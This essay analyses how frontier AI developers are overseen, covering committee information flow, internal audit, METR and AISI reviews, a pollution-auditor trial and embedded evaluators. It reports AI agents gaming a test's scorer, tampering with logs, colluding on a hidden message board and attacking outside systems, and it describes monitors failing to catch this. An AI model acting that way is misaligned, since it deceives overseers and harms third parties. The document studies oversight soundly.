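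Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says that the company suspected them of leaking model designs, and that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A company in that position has good reason to worry about leaks.

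There is no known public reply from the SSC or either of the other groups. They may have replied privately, and a committee has fair reasons not to discuss individual employees. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, was also an awkward place to complain, because Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him.

### What remains disputed

OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say the company was developing its rules as the Hugging Face investigation went along. An outsider could easily check this with the text of the policies, the dates they took effect, and any warnings the three received, but OpenAI has not published these.

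The content of the messages is harder to establish. Someone leaking a design would want messages to disappear, but so would a security researcher who didn't want old conversations kept on a phone. If the messages are gone, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to show whether they contained a leak.

The two sides also differ on METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the researchers' contact with METR, but Korbak says he was told in person, not in writing, that this contact was the reason. Both could be telling the truth if OpenAI accepted that he should talk to METR but objected to what he said. An employee deciding whether to take an evaluator's call would need to know what they are allowed to say.

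Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on October 29 to ask what the three had shared and with whom, why sharing it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin reports that they wanted answers by November 13.

### Why the case matters for the claim

OpenAI could be right about all three researchers, and its committees could still learn less as a result. Other employees don't know the details either. They know that people who worked closely with an outside evaluator lost their jobs, and they may decide to keep quiet.

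A small drop in each person's willingness to speak can matter a lot. Suppose five employees know of a serious flaw, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of telling the committee. The chance that the committee hears from at least one of them is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If each employee's chance of speaking falls to 5 percent, the committee's chance of hearing about the flaw falls to 23 percent. These numbers are invented, and in reality fear spreads between colleagues, so the five would not decide independently.

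Staff spoke up before October, as they did over GPT-6.1 Astra. In their letter, the three dismissed researchers mention a petition on pacing AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. They also praise a culture in which people could disagree openly, which they fear their dismissals will end. Nobody outside the company has measured whether the dismissals have had that effect.

Even when employees raise concerns, those concerns may not reach the committee. According to the House Democrats' letter, which relies on *The New York Times*, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. OpenAI left these warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. It isn't publicly known whether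 the SSC heard of them, and if it relied on the same executives, it may have known no more than Congress did.

A dedicated safety team doesn't guarantee that warnings reach the company's leaders. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, which covers the reported break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team, notes that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. Moving risk specialists next to the engineers may get problems fixed sooner, but it may also leave directors with no single group to ask about risks across the company.

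Koch, Turner and Scorah argue that under voluntary rules a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. They campaign on this subject and take the researchers' side on facts still in dispute. But their argument also applies inside a company, because an executive who decides what an evaluator sees often decides what the directors see too.

### An internal audit team for a frontier developer

Internal auditors look for problems themselves, so they depend less on someone being brave enough to report one. Gomez and colleagues build on Schuett's case for an internal audit team and work out how a frontier developer could set one up.

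The head of the team, the chief audit executive, bases the audit plan on the company's largest risks. Gomez and colleagues compare what audits require at each of three levels.

| What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Skills needed | Disruption to launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: danger tests, filters, refusals | Fast, as new attacks appear | Scarce AI safety specialists | High |
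| The systems around it: access, monitoring, incident response | More slowly | Mostly ordinary IT and security auditing | Medium |
| Governance: who decides, and how warnings reach them | Slowest | Established governance auditing | Low |

Auditing at the governance level takes the fewest resources and directly addresses the information problem. An auditor could pick twenty warnings from the past year, follow each one upward, and record where it stopped. If the sample had included the two employees' warning about monitoring, it would have shown whether that warning reached the SSC.

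OpenAI's SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board, so if the auditors reported only to the company's directors, the SSC would still depend on the company to pass on the findings.

Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors could use into four kinds: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and the design of controls), operational (including interviews and incident records) and technical (including logs, code and test results). An auditor who sees only the first two learns how the company is supposed to work. Interviews and logs are likely to reveal omissions, but they also contain the most sensitive secrets. The paper's options for protecting those secrets include tiers of access, time limits and a clean room, a controlled space for examining sensitive material. Written audit rights would also protect employees, since nobody could accuse them of mishandling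 information they had to give an auditor.

A wholly in-house team keeps secrets inside the company but may seem less independent, while a contractor is more detached but poses a larger security risk. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. This seems sensible, because few people are good at both auditing and attacking language models.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. A company that audits one release a year would leave roughly two out of three unaudited. They recommend different schedules for different subjects, so auditors could review governance once a year and safeguards much more often.

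Even a good audit team can't assure everything. A filter that works in March may fail against a new attack in April. Auditors may also struggle to keep up with unreleased models that change every few days, and they will find little about a decision executives made in an unrecorded conversation. Schuett also worried about preserving auditors' independence in fast-moving companies run by their founders. Even when auditors report a problem, the directors can ignore it.

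Few developers are known to have such a team for AI safety. Alphabet and Amazon have internal auditors, as large listed companies generally do, but a team that checks accounts and ordinary business risks may never look at a model's safeguards. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 goes further and says the framework is subject to the company's independent internal audit, but it does not describe the auditors' skills or how often they examine models. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in December 2025 that assurance at frontier developers covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Developers did commission outside tests of particular models and obtain security certificates, but these are narrower in scope.

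### Questions about a committee's sources

In 2024 a group of senators asked OpenAI to describe its reporting channels "and to whom those channels report", in a letter on the website of the Office of Senator Schatz. The second half of that question is easy to overlook, because a hotline that leads to the chief executive's staff gives the committee no new source. A company could answer the following without revealing anything about its models:

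- Does the committee get full test reports or a summary, and who writes the summary?
- When did it last meet a member of the red team without a manager in the room?
- Who reads reports to the hotline first, and how many reached the committee last year?
- Does the committee hear from both sides before the company dismisses someone who has raised a safety concern?
- Can it hire advisers without management's approval, and how much may it spend?
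- Does an internal audit team examine safety controls, and does the committee see its reports unedited?
- What was the last serious problem that the committee learned about from someone other than management?

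## Compare the company's own findings with what outsiders found

In the public cases since 2025, outsiders sometimes found facts the company didn't have, but more often the company had the facts and misjudged them. If outsiders who examined a developer's models and incidents always agreed with its own staff, and for the same reasons, the developer could fairly say that outside review adds little beyond reassurance.

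### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering February to July, gives the company's own estimates of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, where a model acts in ways its developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company attributed the change to recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests, but thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

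Those arguments build on one another. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it hasn't noticed is very unlikely. It adds that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases.

The company also had Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the report assesses, review the argument with access to internal messages, documents and code. A reviewer that is also the subject of the review would get the lowest grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

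Anthropic then let three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, read the internal version. In October, their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

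Even when a company and an outside reviewer reach the same risk rating, their reasons matter because they affect how each will rate the next model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company puts the chance that its model is dangerously misaligned at 1 percent, and the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe at 10 percent, for an overall risk of 0.1 percent. A reviewer who puts the two figures at 10 percent and 1 percent gets the same result. If the next model is so capable that both put the second figure at 50 percent, the company's estimate rises to 0.5 percent and the reviewer's to 5 percent. Models become more capable every few months, so a rating that relies on a model's limited capabilities goes out of date quickly.

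Insiders could have reached METR's conclusions without help. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report, and Anthropic had listed some of the weaknesses in its case, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The review added a separate judgement that the public could read. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

METR has twice reviewed another part of these reports, which covers the risk that AI automates research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February rating of "very low" but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on this evidence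 alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including results from its own tests. Anyone at Anthropic with the survey answers could have caught the miscount, but independent test results had to come from outside the company.

The second of these reviews, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November. METR had much better access this time and again agreed that the risk was low, but it thought the models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a capability level meant to give warning before the danger becomes serious. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can compare the conclusions more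 easily than the reasons.

METR did not reject Anthropic's overall rating in any of these three reviews, which is evidence that Anthropic's staff are not hiding an obvious danger. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about warning thresholds and about how well Anthropic's monitoring works, and a company uses both to decide when to add safeguards.

### What METR added on the Hugging Face attack

According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI initially said that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to steal the solutions to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

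According to METR's investigation, published on August 26, the agents had a different motive and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on the investigation under contract to METR. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They spent the following days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

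The remedy depends on what the agents are trying to do. If they are trying to get the answers, a company can lock the answers away. If they are trying to fool whatever grades them, locking up one set of answers does little, because every test has a grader. The company would then have to look at how it trains models to seek high scores.

OpenAI could have worked this out alone, since it had the agents' messages and logs, and the investigators spent only six days at its offices. Neither explanation makes the company look good, so its first version was probably an honest early guess. METR also had more time, because its report came out five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. But without a second investigation, outsiders would have had only OpenAI's first explanation.

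METR also found that 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were fake. This is a serious problem for both internal and external reviewers, because transcripts are normally the main evidence of what an agent did. A committee that received a summary of the transcripts would have had no way to tell that some were fake.

The investigation was also limited because it concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. The suspicious activity on June 27 happened before that period.

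METR, an outside group, stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents in a pilot exercise and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

In September, a group called Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had written about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki. The agents had shared answers and ways around the restrictions on their test environment. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It isn't clear whether OpenAI already knew about the posts. The researchers could find them without the company's permission because the wiki was public.

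### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The failure of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a detailed account of it. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before it launched a model update. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not call it sycophantic. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, though its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

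The company therefore had to decide whether to act on the good numbers or on its testers' unease. It acted on the numbers, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI's A/B test was less independent of the model's training than it looked, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI had added a new training reward based on these ratings, and believes this probably made the model more agreeable. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the test, and including more users would not have fixed this.

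Some insiders had already noticed that something was wrong, without an outsider's help. But no rule let a vague objection from an expert delay a launch. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they focused on harm by malicious users. The company's account does not mention the SSC.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test covered this rule. An outside auditor, as well as an internal one, could have found this gap months earlier by comparing the Model Spec with the list of launch tests, without using the model.

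OpenAI deserves credit for its response. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began withdrawing it on Monday. It then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. But millions of people were using ChatGPT that weekend, and OpenAI discovered the problem partly through their complaints.

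### Meta's chatbot guidelines

Meta's reviewers approved written rules that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the rules were in an internal guide for staff and contractors, more than 200 pages long, on what the chatbots were allowed to say. The guide banned some content, such as describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, which suggests that somebody had considered what the limits should be.

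Reuters reported that Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

The three departments and the ethicist who approved the draft were all judging it for the same employer, so their approvals were not four independent checks. Each may have assumed that another department had dealt with the question of children. When reviewers' errors are correlated in this way, five reviewers are less useful than two independent ones.

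The problem was plain from the wording of the document, so Meta's staff needed no more information to find it. An ordinary parent would probably have objected within a minute. Meta's staff may have objected too, and lost the argument before the final version. Reuters needed only a copy of the text and the freedom to publish it, not special expertise.

The leaked document doesn't show which worse ideas the same reviewers had already rejected, so it is proof of one bad decision but not of how the process usually worked.

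### Problems that Anthropic found itself

The best evidence for the companies is Anthropic's search of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began checking 141,006 test runs on July 23 for signs that Claude had reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. On July 27 it notified the organisations it could reach, and on July 30 it published its findings.

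All three attacks happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the attacks.

No outsider could have done this search without the company's records, and the victims might never have known. Anthropic also chose to publish findings that embarrassed it.

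Even so, Anthropic started the search because another company, OpenAI, had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. The oldest of the three cases dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's files for about three months.

Anthropic's first search also missed a January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but another setup error kept it running. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information. Anthropic found this case itself in August, but only because staff were collecting transcripts to give to METR for an outside review and came across a set of test runs that the search had overlooked.

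After that, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and Claude found the four known incidents again but no others as severe.

Anthropic's test of whether its new monitoring tools would have caught the original attacks gives a reason for caution about that result. One type of monitor, which looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, missed the case involving Mythos 5 because it concluded from the model's reasoning that everything was a simulation. Claude could make a similar mistake when it reviews Claude's transcripts. The company's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour reliably.

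### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed more than its count of them. In July it wrote that they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had reasonably believed it was in a simulation. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that the company made a similar argument in a letter to Congress and later backed away from it. Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

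Anthropic then tested its own explanation. Its researchers took the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. They edited the evidence the model saw and restarted it from points partway through. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, stronger signs of reality should have stopped it, but they mostly didn't. The model admitted more often that it might do real harm, but it usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

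When the researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the earlier conversation, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded in September that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing its task, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

This is a good example of internal review. Anthropic corrected its public position within six weeks, before METR had finished investigating, and its researchers ran experiments that outsiders could not easily have run. But Anthropic was the only source, and a legislator who acted on the July version before the correction would have been misled.

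The incidents also showed a gap in the company's testing before release. Anthropic admits that its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. An outside tester might have thought of such an exercise, although Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises in these incidents, did not notice the open connection either.

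### What British testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found similar behaviour in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise, as was normal for its tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this on August 4, five days after Anthropic's first disclosure.

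Anthropic would probably have found this tendency eventually, because it was already studying its own incidents. But AISI's figure came from a separate test, which made it harder to blame the results on one faulty setup.

In October, Anthropic and AISI published their analyses side by side. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models more often realised they were in a test and adjusted their behaviour.

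In Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They may only have become better at spotting tests, in which case a committee could learn little from the drop about how they would behave in the real world. A committee that read only the company's analysis might not learn that this possibility remained open.

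AISI's test also caused the harm it was measuring. Outside evaluators can be careless too, so a developer has good reason to require security rules before giving them a powerful model without safeguards.

### How long detection took

| Problem | Who found it | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | OpenAI, after launch | About two days |
| First three Claude incidents | Anthropic, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the oldest |
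| Claude incident of January 2026 | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | About seven months |
| Missing bioweapon filters on contractors' chats | Anthropic | Eleven months |

The last of these problems came out in the August risk report. Anthropic normally screens conversations for dangerous requests with programs called classifiers, but for eleven months these did not cover certain chats with contractors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings, says that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. The Next Web puts the number of chats at 133 million, or roughly 400,000 a day.

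The problem found fastest was in a product the public was using, and complaints arrived at once. The problems found more slowly arose in tests or contractors' work, where nobody outside the company could see them. Outside review is therefore likely to add most before release and inside the company, where outsiders also have the least access.

### How common outside testing is

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the summer 2025 edition, only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological or cyber attacks. That count includes companies' own tests as well as outside ones, so at most three companies reported substantial outside testing.

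Outside testing has since spread to models that companies use internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot study of whether AI agents inside a company could start operating without its permission, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major companies, according to The Decoder. Amazon and xAI did not take part.

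Participation is voluntary, so a company can take part one month and decline the next. Muncaster cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, weeks after AISI had reported the trouble with Mythos 5. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the day after the newspaper's report.

### The successes nobody hears about

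Public cases make internal review look worse than it is. If the red team in the imagined release had caught the router attack and engineers had fixed it properly, no newspaper would have covered it. Kolter's two requests to delay models became public only because of a lawsuit.

Outsiders can't learn much about how good a company's reviewers are by counting its public failures. A company with five public failures could have caught 95 of 100 serious problems or 5 of 10. Companies could settle the matter by publishing how many problems their internal bodies find, but an outsider would need to check the figures because companies choose which successes to disclose.

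Outside reviewers benefit from a similar bias. People remember the flaws they discover, and nobody can list the ones they missed.

Comparisons are fairest when a company and an outsider examine the same question and both publish their results, whatever they are. Anthropic did this when it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) together with one review by an internal team and another by METR. Such comparisons would be more useful if the company recorded its internal reviewers' conclusions before they saw the outsider's, so that readers could see what each side had missed.

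## Check whether the outside evaluators are independent too

Developers choose most of the outsiders who examine them. OpenAI let METR into its offices after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review. A company facing calls for oversight can therefore argue that hiring outsiders would cost money and gain nothing, because they would be no more independent than its own committee.

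Outside evaluators can lack independence too. The best evidence is a trial in India, where hired pollution auditors did a very bad job until researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work.

### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered heavily polluting plants to send the state's pollution regulator an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

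Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, over the audit years 2009 and 2010. For 233 plants, chosen at random, they changed four things:

- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
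- **Pay:** a central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

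The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Those auditors falsely reported readings as within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits, and many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new arrangement were 23 percentage points, or 80 percent, less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant.

Pollution at the reformed plants fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, probably because the regulator punished them hardest. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than 10 times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5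 times the limit.

Some audit firms, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, worked both at plants that had hired them directly and at plants the researchers had assigned to them. The same firm reported more truthfully at the assigned plants. This is the most useful result for judging AI evaluators, because it suggests that the problem was the terms of the job more than the character of the people doing it.

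The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers did not test the bonuses on a separate random group. They also warn that over a longer period the people doing the back-checks might start colluding with the auditors. The regulator was convinced enough to require random assignment from 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials.

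### What carries over to AI

Outside evaluators can have this conflict of interest too. An evaluator that wants a developer to invite it back has a reason to soften its findings, even if it takes no money, because its research depends on access to unreleased models, which only developers can give.

The Gujarat result therefore partly supports the company's objection, since an outsider whom the company picks, pays and can drop may be worth little. A legislator who requires "an outside audit" without setting the terms could get what Gujarat had before 2009. But the trial shows that better terms can make the same outsiders much more honest. The developer usually writes those terms, so a company that complains about dependent evaluators can fix much of the problem itself, for example by letting a government body or an independent fund choose and pay them.

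Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same pipe, but AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. Rechecking results is easier with AI, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model, while a factory's waste water changes from day to day. A second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests on the saved model months later.

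Gujarat also had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the trial, whereas few organisations can examine a frontier model. Those organisations have different skills, so random assignment could send a specialist in models' internal workings to inspect a company's incident reporting. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit audits of AI companies.

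Enforcement is the largest gap. Plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, while a developer that gets a bad report from an evaluator may face only embarrassment. Better reports might then inform the public without changing the company's behavior.

Finally, an auditor in Gujarat could collect a sample at the outlet without understanding the whole factory, but an AI evaluator needs the developer to provide access to its systems. Paying evaluators independently does not help if they cannot see the evidence.

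### The September promise

Because of that problem, several companies turned in 2026 to embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices and systems for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Such tests also don't examine the company's own procedures, including whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model.

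Anthropic was the first to pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as its employees. Sam Altman followed on September 12 with a promise of "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

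Giving a company time for repairs before a finding is published is reasonable when the finding would help attackers. It makes much less sense when the finding is that a committee ignored a warning, because nobody can exploit that information. A fixed deadline would stop the company from using repairs as an excuse to delay bad news.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published at the end of September 2026, warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if decision-makers ignored their findings. Apollo became one of OpenAI's assessors six weeks later.

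### What the four assessors examine

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on November 16, 2026. The four organisations have quite different jobs.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

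METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which let METR set its own priorities within the agreed run, access and resources. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

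Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring instead of doing the task. Apollo will also look at OpenAI's evaluations, so each organisation's report will be a partial check on the other's, which is the closest the programme comes to a Gujarat back-check.

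Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz is right that this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is not oversight.

Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a sign of good motives. That is fair, but Goodfire's owners could still profit from a later offer, so a conflict disclosure should include any talks about a sale.

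### Access to systems and people

According to OpenAI, assessors get some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies saved during training). Access depends on the assessment. Assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the conditions. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. They can also review selected internal tests, many transcripts of earlier runs and some safety case documents. If they want more, they have to ask, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee.

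Contact with staff is more restricted. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

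Assessors who can interview only company-approved employees may miss a serious flaw. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5 of 200 employees in relevant teams know of such a flaw, and the company approves 20 of the 200 for interviews. If it picked the 20 at random, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one of them knew. Choosing the people closest to the work would raise that chance, and leaving out known complainers would lower it. The assessors may not be able to tell how the company chose the list.

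Even when an employee does talk, Apollo can't publish what it hears until OpenAI confirms the information in a formal statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report this and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

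This rule protects OpenAI against rumours, since the engineer might be wrong. But a request for confirmation could also show managers who had been talking. After the October dismissals, some employees may decide that talking isn't worth the risk.

### Money, conflicts and disputes

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and temporary office space. This is better than the usual arrangement in Gujarat, but an unpaid assessor needs donors or other income, so a programme that relies on unpaid work can only be as large as those sources allow. In its earlier work with outside testers, OpenAI offered to pay all of them and said payment never depended on the results. That isn't enough, because a plant in Gujarat could pressure its auditor without writing a favourable result into the contract, simply by being able to hire someone else the next year.

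OpenAI says the pilot's rules include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These matter because people move between developers and evaluators. Korbak and colleagues mention in their letter that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October, was a founding member of Apollo. Such moves are normal in a small field, and outsiders who have never worked with a developer may not know where to look. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

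Apollo and OpenAI have also done several research projects together, including tests of OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming. The shared work makes Apollo quicker and better informed. It may also make Apollo less blunt, since psychologists whom Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member before the pilot starts, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs some power like this when it gives outsiders access to its most valuable secrets, but it could misuse that power to keep out a known critic. Publishing the number of people rejected and the general reasons would make that harder.

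If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the SSC, or raise concerns with the SSC directly. The final appeal is therefore to an internal body, which is less independent than an outside arbitrator but more independent than OpenAI's executives.

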